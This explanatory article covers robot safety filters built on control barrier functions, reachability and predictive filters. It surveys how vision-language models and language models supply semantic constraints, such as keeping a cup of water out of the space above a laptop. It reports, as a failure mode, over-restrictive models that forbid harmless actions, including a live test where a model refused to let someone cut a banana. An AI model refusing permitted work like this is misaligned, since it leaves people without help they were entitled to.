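# Semantic safety constraints from vision-language models in robot safety filters

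## What a robot safety filter does and what a semantic constraint adds

A robot safety filter is software that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks every command before the motors carry it out and changes only those that would break a safety constraint. Engineers call the controller the nominal policy, and it can be a trained neural network, a hand-written program or a person with a joystick. Hsu, Hu and Fisac explain in *The Safety Filter* (2023) that this arrangement is appealing because it separates safety from performance, so a team can design the nominal policy for the task alone and leave the filter to prevent catastrophic failures.

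Most safety filters use geometric constraints, such as keeping the arm clear of the table and of its own links. When a robot arm carries a full cup of water past an open laptop, a collision filter compares surfaces and treats the air above the keyboard as free space, so it lets the cup pass there, although a person would avoid that path. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter around this case. Their arm may carry a dry sponge over the laptop but has to take a cup of water around it, because water can damage electronics. The laptop's shape and position are the same in both cases. A rule like this is a semantic constraint, which depends on what objects are and how people use them as well as on where their surfaces lie.

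In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why semantic safety rules can't simply be written down in advance. There are endlessly many of them (no blanket on a space heater, no uncut blueberry for a one-year-old), and nobody has a good state description that captures both the physics of a scene and its meaning. They also concede that the border between physical and semantic safety is blurred, since spilled water does physical damage, as a collision does. Along the spectrum from physical to semantic safety, hazards differ in how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to occur. Researchers have therefore turned to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, to supply the rules while the robot works. The filter itself comes from older control theory.

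### States, commands and the safe set

The state x is the list of numbers that suffices to predict how the robot will move, for example its joint angles and, for a heavy or fast machine, its velocities as well. The command u is what the controller can set at each instant. Much of the theory assumes control-affine dynamics:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here ẋ is the state's rate of change, f(x) is the part of the motion that doesn't depend on the command, and g(x) describes the command's effect. Brunke and colleagues use a seven-joint arm whose state is its joint angles and whose command is its joint velocities, so f is zero and the command directly sets ẋ.

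A function h gives every state a score, and the safe set contains the states where h(x) ≥ 0. In many systems h is the distance to a forbidden zone, but distance alone is not always enough. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. As an illustration, suppose an arm is moving a cup at 0.30 m/s and can brake at 0.5 m/s², so it needs 0.09 m to stop. If the forbidden zone is 0.05 m away, the arm can no longer stop in time, and a sound h must be negative in that state too. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, show that the safe set for a simulated car on a race track shrinks inward from the track's edge as speed rises. For an arm that follows velocity commands almost immediately, the braking distance is negligible and distance can serve as h.

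### The control barrier function and the quadratic program

A result by Nagumo from the 1940s says, roughly, that a system stays inside a set if h is not falling at any point on the set's boundary. Control barrier functions (CBFs) extend this condition to the interior, so that the robot slows before it reaches the edge. A function h is a CBF if at every state some allowed command satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

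where ḣ is the rate of change of h under command u, and α is a positive number. (The general theory replaces αh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) Far from the boundary h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero and may not fall at all.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) states the theorem that makes this useful. If h is a CBF whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary of the safe set, then a robot that starts in the set stays there under any controller that satisfies the inequality everywhere and whose output does not jump abruptly between nearby states. The inequality also drives the robot back towards the set if noise or a modelling error pushes it out.

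Many commands may satisfy the inequality, and the filter picks the one closest to what the nominal policy asked for:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

Because the dynamics are affine in u, the constraint is linear in u and the problem is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization that a computer can solve inside the control loop. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed the method with automotive applications in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. Brunke and colleagues solve their quadratic program 45 times a second. Each additional constraint adds an inequality to the same program, so the filter can enforce collision avoidance, joint limits and the laptop rule together.

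As a one-dimensional illustration, suppose the forbidden zone extends 0.20 m horizontally from the laptop's centre. The cup is 0.30 m from the centre, and the nominal policy commands it to approach at 0.30 m/s. Let h be the distance to the centre minus 0.20 m, so h = 0.10 m, and let α = 2 per second. Under the inequality, h can fall at no more than 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 m/s, so the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.20 m/s. In two dimensions, it would leave any sideways motion unchanged.

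The limit tightens as the cup gets closer. If the nominal policy keeps pushing the cup toward the zone, h shrinks as 0.10·e^(−2t). After one second the cup is about 1.4 cm from the zone and moving at under 3 cm/s, and it never enters. α sets how early the filter intervenes. The first correction comes 0.35 m from the centre with α = 2, and 0.275 m from it with α = 4. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a system that adjusts α directly. A VLM scores how much caution the scene requires, and α falls as a mobile robot nears a person. The forbidden zone stays the same, but the robot approaches it more gently.

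### Reachability filters and predictive filters

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis finds all states from which the robot can no longer avoid a given set of failures. For each state it computes a value V(x), the largest safety margin that any sequence of commands could maintain from there on. If V is negative, no controller can prevent the failure. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 therefore form the largest possible safe set for the given robot and failures, whereas the safe set of a hand-built CBF is often smaller. The usual filter lets the nominal policy run until V reaches zero and then switches to the command that raises V fastest. In the example, the cup would travel at its full 0.30 m/s up to the zone and then stop. Wang and colleagues note that such switching can make the robot chatter when the nominal policy keeps pushing at the boundary. The classical method computes V over a grid of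 all states, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. This makes it awkward to use with semantic constraints, because the set of failures changes whenever the robot swaps a sponge for a cup. However, *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor, so reachability need not remain an offline method.

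A predictive filter, such as the one Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) describe in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, searches for a backup plan at every time step instead of relying on a safe set precomputed for the whole state space. The plan must begin as close as possible to the requested command, respect all constraints for a fixed number of steps and end in a small region that the designers already know to be safe, such as a standstill. If a plan can begin with the requested command, the command goes through unchanged. If the search finds no plan, the robot follows the rest of the last plan that worked. For the cup, this would mean checking many times a second that the arm can still stop short of the laptop. The method needs a good model of the robot. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that small deviations from the model can make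 the filter fail, and they add a recovery mechanism for that case.

The choice among the three depends mainly on the robot. Wang and colleagues recommend grid-based reachability or an analytical CBF when the state has few dimensions and the equations of motion are available, and learned versions when the state has many dimensions. Semantic work has tended to use CBFs, partly because they require few inputs. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) chose them in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* because they need only a dynamics model, a barrier function and a nominal command.

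### From image to filtered command

None of these filters can infer that water can damage a laptop. A VLM often can, but its output is text and takes seconds to produce. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) similarly argues that a physical filter cannot infer that handing over a knife is dangerous, while a semantic reasoner cannot act fast enough to prevent a collision. Semantic safety filters chain the two, with the VLM supplying constraints that the physical filter enforces.

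| Link | Result for the cup and laptop | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Image to hazard | "Do not hold the water above the laptop" | The model overlooks the laptop, takes the full cup for an empty one, or forbids something harmless |
| Hazard to geometry | A region in metres, at and above the laptop | A wrong label or a noisy depth reading puts the region in the wrong place |
| Geometry to constraint | A function h that is negative inside the region | The fitted shape leaves out part of the danger, such as the reach of a splash |
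| Constraint to command | 0.20 m/s in place of 0.30 m/s | The motors lag, the constraints conflict, or the region appears when the cup is already inside it |

The system of Brunke and colleagues first builds a map of labelled objects from 50 to 200 colour-and-depth images of the scene. A large language model (a text-only relative of the VLM) then receives the names of the held object and each nearby object, and outputs whether a relation such as "above" would be unsafe. For the laptop, the program stretches the measured shape upwards, beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth surface around it. The last step is the quadratic program.

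Ravichandran and colleagues apply the chain to mobile robots in a system called CORE. Their VLM looks at the camera image directly and returns short rules such as "around the wet floor sign". A segmentation model finds the matching pixels, and depth data projects them onto a map of the floor. Other designs use the model's judgement differently. In *VLSA* (2025), the vision-language component identifies the most critical obstacle in the workspace, and a CBF filter corrects the robot's motion to avoid it. In *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), a VLM predicts physical events, such as a loose ceiling fixture that may fall within eight seconds, and the filter keeps the robot away from where the object would land.

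CORE is useful for judging the links because its developers traced every failure to one of them. In 60 simulated trials, half of them with a goal that would lead the robot into a forbidden area, the system failed three times. Two failures came from the VLM's reading of the scene and one from placing the rule on the map. On a real four-legged robot, the system failed in 4 of 30 trials. One failure came from an overly restrictive VLM, and the other three from misdetected objects or misplaced constraints. The CBF filter enforced every correctly placed boundary in both settings. A filter with only geometric constraints, run for comparison, stopped none of the unsafe tasks. The trials were few and covered only a few scenes, but they suggest that the weakness is in the steps before the CBF filter.

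The VLM can also identify the right constraint too late, as it did in the simulated failures of scene reading. In a separate test, the model used in CORE took 4.1 seconds on average to answer. A robot moving at 0.30 m/s covers more than a metre in that time. CORE's safety argument therefore relies on the assumption that perception identifies a dangerous region before the robot enters it.

### What the proof covers

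Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee states the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified class of failures, and does not promise absolute safety. *When World Models Lie* (2026) names two such conditions for classical filters: known dynamics and a well-specified set of failures. An engineer who fences off a factory cell can defend the second condition fairly well, but it becomes the doubtful one when a VLM specifies the failures from a camera image. Any guarantee for the whole system depends on that specification being correct.

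In the cup example, water might in fact be able to splash onto the laptop from 0.28 m, even though the chain set the forbidden zone at 0.20 m. The filter would slow the cup exactly as before, but the cup would cross the true limit after about a tenth of a second, with h positive throughout. The proof would still hold, because it covers the set that the filter was given. The central question for semantic safety filters is whether that set lies inside the truly safe one.

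*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder example. A robot moves a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm keeps its distance from the pitcher and every check passes, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. The robot's description of the scene doesn't connect the lamp to the pitcher, so the robot has no constraint that would prevent this.

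In experiments by Brunke and colleagues, people steered a robot arm holding a cup of water near a laptop and books. The arm violated constraints in 41.90% of time steps with a geometry-only filter and in none with the semantic filter. The system itself had generated the semantic constraints counted, so the result is good evidence that the filter enforces its constraints but little evidence that those constraints were right.

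The system can miss a real hazard, which leaves unsafe states inside the safe set, or it can forbid something harmless, which restricts the robot's movement unnecessarily. Brunke and colleagues tested the constraints separately, on a benchmark of just over 50. After prompt tuning, their language model found 99% of the true constraints, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. At least on that benchmark, the arm would seldom lack a constraint it needed but would make many unnecessary detours.

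## Getting safety rules from a model or from a person's words

A filter enforces whatever constraints it receives, so a person or a model must first decide what to forbid. A model can judge each pair of objects in the scene, translate a person's instruction to the robot into constraints, or apply general rules written in advance to what the camera shows. These methods leave different amounts of judgement to the model. When it judges pairs of objects, it has to recognise the hazard itself. When it translates an instruction, the person has already named the hazard, and the model has to interpret the person's words. People can read and edit general rules before the robot moves, but the model still has to judge whether a rule applies to the scene.

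### Asking about each pair of objects

The results depend heavily on how the designer questions the model. Brunke and colleagues got their benchmark results by asking GPT-4o about one pair at a time. When they asked for all the constraints in a scene at once, GPT-4o found 78% of the true constraints, down from 99%, and only 29% of its proposals were correct, down from 60%.

For each object in the scene, the model judges a fixed set of 12 spatial relations, such as "above", "under" and "around", rather than answering in free text. The system also asks whether the arm should move more cautiously near the object and whether it may rotate what it holds. It asks each spatial question several times and takes the majority answer. A table with 17 objects, as in one demonstration, gives 204 combinations of object and relation before any repeats, and most of the answers can change when the robot picks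 up something else.

As an illustration, a query could tell the model that the robot is holding a nearly full cup of water and that an open laptop stands on the table, and then ask: "Is it unsafe for the cup to be above the laptop, even if the two never touch?" The query would also list the permitted fields and values, so that the answer comes back in a form that a program can read:

```
{
  "held_object":  "cup of water",
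  "scene_object": "laptop_1",
  "relation":     "above",
  "verdict":      "unsafe",
  "caution":      true,
  "rotation":     "constrained",
  "reason":       "spilled water can damage electronics"
}
```

The name "laptop_1" links the answer to one object on the robot's map, and the program uses "above" to determine which region to build around it. The answer contains no distances, because the program takes the laptop's size and position from the depth measurements. The filter does not use the reason given in the answer, but a person can use it when checking the constraint.

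### Translating a sentence into temporal logic

A person might instead tell the robot, "Don't carry the cup over the laptop until the lid is on." Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules of this kind. Its basic units are propositions that are true or false at each moment, such as over(cup, laptop). The symbol ¬ means "not" and □ means "always", so a permanent ban is

□ ¬over(cup, laptop)

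The instruction about the lid needs the operator U, for "until":

¬over(cup, laptop) U lid_on(cup)

The formula is true if the lid goes on at some point and the cup is never over the laptop before then. The English sentence also fits two other formulas, so the speaker may not have meant exactly this one. Under this formula, a robot that leaves the lid off and keeps the cup at the other end of the room breaks the rule, because the lid never goes on. A weaker operator, W, removes that requirement. With either operator, the rule stops applying once the lid has been on, so the robot could take it off again and carry the open cup over the laptop. The formula □(over(cup, laptop) → lid_on(cup)) prevents this by permitting the cup over the laptop only while the lid is on.

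Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, used GPT-4 to translate such sentences in stages. Given "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", for example, GPT-4 first extracts the phrases that refer to objects. The program then matches each phrase to the most similar entry in a list of known objects, so "fish" becomes the salmon. GPT-4 translates the sentence with letters in place of the objects, which gives ¬is_grabbed(A) U is_in(B, C), and the program replaces the letters with the objects. An expert checks the result, which is easier than writing a formula from scratch.

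The program joins all the formulas with "and" and converts them into an automaton, a diagram of states that records which rules are still pending. It checks each action beforehand and blocks any that would lead to a violation. When an action is blocked, the language model that plans the task receives an explanation and tries again.

Yang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. When they put the rules into the planner's prompt in English, 56% of runs were free of violations. Translating the rules into formulas without checking them raised this to 84% for rules about the order of visiting rooms and to 94% for more varied rules about objects. With formulas that an expert had checked, the rate was 100% in both tests. Mistranslation also reduced task completion. In the room tests, the robot completed 76% of tasks with unchecked formulas and 98% with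 checked ones. On a real four-legged robot with up to ten rules per task, the planner stayed safe in 34% of runs with English rules and in all runs with checked formulas.

The perfect scores depend on two conditions that the researchers arranged. The formulas were correct, and the program always had the correct truth value of each proposition, which it could read directly from the simulator. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) states a similar limit for robots that plan from translated instructions. Its correctness claim is relative to the translated specification, the specification's grounding in the scene, and the modelled actions.

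Translation has improved since 2023, but the results still need checking. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 91% on commands with an open set of places and objects, 97% on commands for a mine rover and 74% on a set of deeply nested formulas. GPT-6 Astra came within three points of it on each set. The tests cover robot instructions in general, including prohibitions. A person's safety rules are usually simpler than the nested formulas, but a sentence that combines "whenever", "unless" and "until" produces nesting too.

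### From a sentence to numbers a controller can use

A barrier function needs a margin that shrinks as the robot approaches the limit, which a true-or-false LTL proposition doesn't provide. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) therefore had GPT-4o fill in a template for a mobile robot, with fields for the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance and maximum forward and turning speeds. "Keep 0.25 m away from cars" becomes an exclusion constraint with the object "car" and a buffer of 0.25 m. Image segmentation finds the object, and depth data places it on a map.

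The program then computes a number l(x) for each constraint and treats every state with l(x) − buffer ≤ 0 as a failure. For an exclusion zone, l is the distance to the object's outline on the map. For a speed limit, l is the limit minus the current speed. For a vague instruction such as "be extra careful near stairs", l is the larger of these two values, so the robot violates the rule only if it is both too close and too fast. A predictive filter samples possible motions and keeps the robot out of the failure states.

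The researchers ran each instruction five times in simulation, with noise-free sensors, and compared the system with a filter that had only geometric constraints.

| Type of rule | Example | Rule kept, language-based filter | Rule kept, geometry only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion zone | Avoid the swimming pool | 100% | 25% |
| Spatial relation | Don't go beneath the table | 100% | 80% |
| Buffer | Stay 0.25 m from cars | 100% | 0% |
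| Speed | Move slowly on the carpet | 93% | 17% |
| Combination | Avoid the table and go slowly on the carpet | 93% | 33% |
| Vague intent | Be extra careful near stairs | 100% | 0% |

The robot lost time because of this. It reached its goal safely in 92% of runs with rules about going beneath things, but in only 60% of runs with vague instructions. In the other runs it ran out of time, either because the forbidden region had grown too large or because the filter kept overriding the planner. Only ten runs used vague instructions. One of the two vague instructions, "Fruits can fall from the trees", contains no prohibition, so the model had to infer one.

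In a separate test of the translation step, GPT-4o filled in the template correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and returned a request for clarification in the other eight. Those requests are safer than wrong constraints, which would have gone unnoticed. However, the test used only 12 instructions, and the researchers who ran it had also written the template and the prompt.

Some designs don't use a template. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model writes the barrier function itself from a stated requirement. In a driving simulation, it produced functions of different forms for the same lane-keeping rule, and the car behaved identically with all of them. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a learned filter that takes the sentence directly as input. Versions that used camera images satisfied the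 constraints to some degree, but their collision rates stayed high on two tasks. This design also leaves no written constraint for a person to inspect.

### Constraints as code over keypoints

A template with an object and a distance is too coarse for many manipulation tasks, where it matters which part of an object is where. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReKep*, had GPT-4o write constraints as short Python functions over keypoints, which are numbered 3D points on the surfaces of objects. Vision software proposes the points and prints their numbers on the camera image. The model receives this image and the task, and writes functions that refer to the points by number. For the cup and the laptop, such a function could look like this (an illustration):

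```
def cup_clear_of_laptop(k):
    return 0.20 - norm(k[0][:2] - k[3][:2])
```

Here k[0] is a point on the cup, k[3] is the middle of the laptop, and the function compares their horizontal distance with 0.20 m. In ReKep, a constraint is satisfied when the result is zero or less. Barrier functions use the opposite convention, h(x) ≥ 0, so the sign would need to be reversed. A tracker supplies the positions 20 times a second, so the model doesn't have to estimate where the cup is, but it does have to choose the right points and the 0.20 m threshold.

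ReKep divides a task into stages and gives each stage two kinds of constraints. When the robot pours tea, a sub-goal constraint requires the spout to be above the cup at the end of one stage, and a path constraint requires the teapot to stay upright throughout that stage. Path constraints are more like safety rules, although ReKep uses them to plan the motion and has no separate filter.

Across seven tasks with ten trials each, the robots succeeded in 44.3% of trials with constraints from the model and in 68.6% with constraints from people. These figures measure task success, so they are little direct evidence about safety. The point tracker caused the most errors. Other common causes were keypoints that the vision software failed to propose and functions that referred to the wrong keypoint. Both of these would be serious in a safety constraint. A function with the wrong keypoint number still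 runs and returns plausible values, but for another object.

Later work keeps the format but changes the source of the constraints. In *EmboAlign* (2026), a VLM writes spatial, kinematic and safety constraints over keypoints for six real-robot tasks, and an optimizer uses them to correct the planned trajectory. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) infers the constraints from videos of people doing the task, partly to avoid errors in the prompt and hallucinations by the VLM.

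### Applying a written constitution

Instructions cover only what somebody thought to mention. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tried to cover the rest with a constitution, a list of general rules in plain language that goes into the model's prompt. They generated most of the rules automatically. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro photographs of ordinary homes and offices, and it proposed a dangerous change, such as a chainsaw on the table. An image generator edited the photograph to show the change. Gemini then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene and rules against the bad ones. One of the generated rules was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

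A merging step went through thousands of such rules and kept only those that added something new and did not conflict with the rules already on the list. In an amending step, a language model repeatedly invented a situation in which a rule would lead to a bad result and rewrote the rule to cover it. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would stop a robot surgeon from operating. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

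The researchers built the original ASIMOV benchmark to evaluate the constitutions, using edited images, reports of injuries treated in US hospitals, and ethical dilemmas. The model judges whether an instruction is undesirable, or whether it violates the constitution, and the score is its agreement with human judgements. The published top score of 84.3% is an average over a normal condition and one in which the prompt told the model to swap good and bad but still obey the constitution.

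The normal condition matters more for a robot in ordinary use, and the gains there were modest. Gemini's answers matched people's 83.6% of the time with no constitution and 87.7% with the constitution that had the best average. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model without a constitution, because its question was vaguer. The constitution with the best average was also about 298,000 characters long, too long for most people to review.

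Amending helped some constitutions and harmed others. Five rounds raised a generated set of 32 rules, which had initially done worse than no constitution, from 79.1% to 86.7% in the normal condition. Ten rounds lowered Asimov's Three Laws from 85.1% to 81.5%. An amended rule therefore needs to be tested again against human judgements, even if the new wording looks sensible.

When the instruction was to leave a kitchen with the stove on, Gemini answered with a verdict, a reason, a safer alternative and the number of the relevant rule. A person can easily trace such an answer, but the verdict applies to the whole instruction, and a motion filter needs a region or a limit. One generated rule reads "I should avoid swinging my arm at high speed near any person", and a filter would still need numbers for "high speed" and "near". General rules can also produce false constraints. In a live test,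 the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items.

### Menus, repeated questions and doubt

A fixed menu of constraint types makes answers easy to check and guarantees that a program can read them. Schön and colleagues took this furthest with their own translator. A small model answers set questions, such as whether the robot must never go to a certain place, and a program assembles the formula from the answers, so the translator never generates text. It reached 95.4% on the mine rover commands and took little more than a second per command on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

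They also point out that the translator's accuracy cannot exceed the share of commands whose intended rule is on the menu. For one set of commands, the menu covered 674 of 678. This share can't be measured in a home, because nobody has a list of all the intended rules. A menu of spatial relations has no obvious entry for a lamp cord caught around a pitcher. Free code could express that hazard, provided the model noticed it. *RoboHarness* (2026) offers a compromise for manipulation, with a menu for the most common relations between points and free coordinate constraints for everything else.

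Designers also have to decide what the system does when the model's output is uncertain. Under Brunke and colleagues' majority vote, two "unsafe" answers out of five would not create a constraint. In Feng and colleagues' system, the model sends the user a question, which works only if somebody is there to reply. A more cautious system could add a constraint after a single "unsafe" answer.

Suppose the model answers "unsafe" 80% of the time for a real hazard and 20% of the time for a harmless pair, and that its answers are independent. With five answers, a majority vote catches the real hazard 94% of the time, and a rule that adds a constraint after a single "unsafe" answer catches it more than 99.9% of the time. But on a table with 200 harmless pairs, the majority vote creates about 12 false constraints and the single-answer rule about 134, which could leave the arm with almost no free path.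 It may make sense to reserve the single-answer rule for hazards that could injure someone.

Repeated answers from one model are not really independent. If the model hasn't learned that a certain glass dish can shatter on a hot stove, it will probably give the same wrong answer five times, and neither rule will add the constraint.

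## Turning detected objects into barrier functions

A verdict such as "water above the laptop is unsafe" contains no coordinates. Before the filter can use it, a program has to find the laptop in the camera images, work out its position in metres, choose a region that matches the word "above", and write a function h that is negative inside that region.

### From pixels to labelled objects

*ConceptGraphs* (Gu, Kuwajerwala and colleagues, 2023) describes a mapping procedure that later systems have largely kept. The robot records colour-and-depth images from known camera positions. In each image, a segmentation model outlines everything that looks like an object, without naming it. Another model, CLIP, converts each outlined patch into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Similar images and the texts that describe them have vectors that are close together.

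The depth image then turns the patch's pixels into 3D points. For example, if a camera has a focal length of 600 pixels, a pixel 150 columns to the right of the image centre at a depth of 0.80 m becomes a point 150 × 0.80 / 600 = 0.20 m to the right of the camera's axis. A clustering step removes stray points, and the camera's position places the rest on a common map.

When the next image shows the laptop from another side, the program has to decide whether it is the same laptop. It compares the new patch with each mapped object it overlaps and adds two scores between 0 and 1: the share of the patch's points that have a close neighbour in the object, and the similarity of the feature vectors. The patch joins the best match if the sum exceeds 1.1 and otherwise starts a new object. After the last image, a VLM captions each object from its ten best views, and GPT-4 condenses the captions into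 one name. Human raters accepted an average of 71% of the names across seven scanned rooms.

Open-vocabulary detection reverses the order by taking the names first and then looking for objects that match. A version of ConceptGraphs that worked this way got only 61% of its names right, but detectors have improved since. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that takes a short noun phrase, outlines every match and gives each one an identity that persists through a video, with twice the accuracy of earlier systems. Such a detector finds only what its prompt names, which is a drawback for safety. A robot that searches for laptops and phones gets no outline for the hearing aid beside them. Feng and colleagues combine open-vocabulary and panoptic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or a surface, so their rules can also refer to surfaces such as carpets.

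A correct label is of little use to a safety filter if the 3D points assigned to the object are wrong. *OpenLex3D* (Kassab, Morin et al., 2025) gave the objects in 23 indoor scenes an average of 11 labels each and tested how well mapping methods could retrieve objects from a text query. The score was average precision, which falls with both missed and false matches. Even when a match needed only 25% overlap with the true object, the best score was 25% in clean scans and 19% in cluttered rooms filmed with a phone. Some queries named brands or printed motifs, which a safety rule would rarely need, and all the methods predate SAM 3. Still, for many queries, no predicted object overlapped the right one by even 25%.

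### What a scene graph adds

A 3D scene graph also stores relations between objects. ConceptGraphs links objects whose bounding boxes overlap, prunes the links to a tree, and uses GPT-4 to describe each remaining pair, for example as "a on b". Raters accepted 88% of these relations. But a tree of n objects has only n − 1 links, so the graph omits many true relations.

Relations between objects help a safety filter update forbidden regions as objects move. If the graph records that a phone lies on a book, the program can move the phone's forbidden region when the robot moves the book. Relations can also reveal hazards that no single pair of objects would, such as a towel on a stove burner that the arm could turn on by brushing against the knob.

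*OP3DSG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) builds graphs that include such parts and functions. For every object the system detects, it looks up likely parts in a prepared list (an oven has a door, a handle and buttons) and searches the image for them. It uses geometry to draft the relations between things less than a metre apart, then uses language models to check and extend the draft. On Kim and Kim's own benchmark, the system found 85% of objects and 84% of parts. ConceptGraphs, which they extended to cover parts and reran with GPT-5, found 53% of objects and 17% of parts.

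These figures count an object as found if the right name is among the top three guesses and the predicted box overlaps the true one at all. When Kim and Kim required an overlap of 10%, their system's scores fell to 64% for objects and 26% for parts. That threshold is still lenient for a safety filter, since a 20 cm box can be shifted 16 cm along one side and still pass. The system also recovered only 52% of spatial relations. It therefore makes sense to use the graph to decide which hazards to ask about, and the depth measurements to get the shapes.

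Speed is another obstacle. *Seeing Fast and Slow* (2026) reports that building graphs in real time on a mobile robot's own computer is still difficult. Its system normally builds a coarse graph from a fixed list of classes and switches to a detailed, open-vocabulary graph when a task requires it. If safety rules relied on the coarse graph, a hazard outside the list would be missing from it.

### From a relation to a region in space

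To cover the space above the laptop, Brunke and colleagues copy the laptop's 3D points to a height above the arm's reach and fit one closed surface around the original and copied points. They build similar surfaces for their other relations, such as "under" and "around". The table gives a simple construction for three common rules.

| Rule | Forbidden region | What the program needs besides the object's shape |
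|---|---|---|
| Not above | The shape, stretched upwards past the arm's reach | The direction of gravity |
| Not near | The shape, enlarged by a margin on every side | The size of the margin |
| Not behind | The shape, stretched away from its front | Which side is the front |

"Behind" is the hardest of these spatial relations to turn into a region. A laptop has a front, so the region can start at the back of its screen, but a vase has no front, so "behind the vase" depends on where the speaker is standing. If the program uses the robot's viewpoint instead of the speaker's, it may put the region on the wrong side of the vase, and the filter will then keep the robot out of empty space.

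Unlike an obstacle, a semantic region also need not apply to the whole robot. The cup must stay out of the air above the laptop, but the robot's elbow may pass through it. Brunke and colleagues therefore apply their spatial rules only to the position of the end effector, the hand at the end of the arm. Because the rule constrains a single point, the region must be large enough to allow for the cup's width.

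### Brunke and colleagues' system on a real arm

The system builds its map much as ConceptGraphs does, but names the objects differently. It compares each object's feature vector with the category names in ScanNet200, a dataset of indoor scans, and gives the object the closest one. An object outside that list gets the name of something similar, so the language model evaluates the wrong object. The prompt contains the pair of objects, several worked examples and the user's description of the scene.

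For the surface, the researchers use a superquadric, a family of shapes that runs from ellipsoids to rounded boxes. With the origin at the centre of the region, it has the function

g = (|x/a|^(2/ε₂) + |y/b|^(2/ε₂))^(ε₂/ε₁) + |z/c|^(2/ε₁)

and the barrier is h = g − 1. The lengths a, b and c set the size. With ε₁ = ε₂ = 1 the shape is an ellipsoid, and smaller values make it more like a box. The laptop gets one superquadric for the keyboard and another for the screen, since a single convex shape would also fill the space between them.

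The filter works with joint velocities u, while h depends on the position of the hand. The arm's Jacobian J(q), a matrix that converts joint velocities into hand velocity at joint angles q, connects the two:

ḣ = ∇h · J(q)u

This is still linear in u, so the quadratic program keeps its form.

The main experiment covered eight combinations of scene and held object, with five human-steered trajectories each. With a geometry-only filter, the arm broke constraints in 31 to 65% of time steps in five combinations and broke none in the other three. With the semantic filter, it broke none in any combination. As in the laptop case, the system had generated these constraints itself.

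The researchers also ran the filter on learned policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. In a user study, people steering the arm to move bottles completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it. Constraint violations fell from 5% of the time without the filter to zero with it.

The guarantee assumes that nothing moves unless the robot moves it and that the shape of the held object is known. It does not cover the limit on tilting the held object, which is a penalty in the program's objective, so the arm can exceed that limit when other constraints leave no better option.

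### Why two functions with the same boundary filter differently

Seen from above, an illustrative ellipse around the laptop could be

h = (x/0.20)² + (y/0.15)² − 1

where x and y are the cup's horizontal distances from the laptop's centre in metres. The formula has no height in it, so it forbids the whole column of space above the ellipse, and below it too.

Suppose the cup is at x = 0.30 m and y = 0, and α is 2 per second. Then h = 2.25 − 1 = 1.25, and the slope of h along x is 2 × 0.30/0.20² = 15 per metre. The inequality lets h fall by at most 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 per second, which limits the approach speed to 2.5/15, or about 0.17 m/s. The plain distance barrier in the earlier example allowed 0.20 m/s with the edge of the zone in the same place.

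The speed limit for a direct approach is α times h divided by the slope of h. Dividing h by its slope estimates the distance to the boundary, and the estimate is exact only if the slope stays constant over that distance. The ellipse function gets steeper with distance, so the estimate is 0.083 m when the true distance is 0.10 m. Multiplying h by a constant doesn't change the speed limit, because the slope grows by the same factor. Taking the square root of the sum of squares gives √((x/0.20)² + (y/0.15)²) − 1, which has the same ellipse as its boundary but allows 0.20 m/s again.

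A box-like superquadric increases the effect because setting ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.2 raises the exponents from 2 to 10. All three functions in the table reach zero at x = 0.20 m. The limits apply to a cup moving straight towards the laptop.

| Barrier function | h at 0.30 m | Speed limit at 0.30 m | Speed limit at 1.00 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the edge | 0.10 | 0.20 m/s | 1.60 m/s |
| Ellipse | 1.25 | 0.17 m/s | 0.96 m/s |
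| Box-like superquadric | 57 | 0.06 m/s | 0.20 m/s |

All three functions keep the cup out of the zone, but the box-like function limits the cup's speed to 0.20 m/s while the zone is still 0.80 m away. The function's value at that point is almost ten million.

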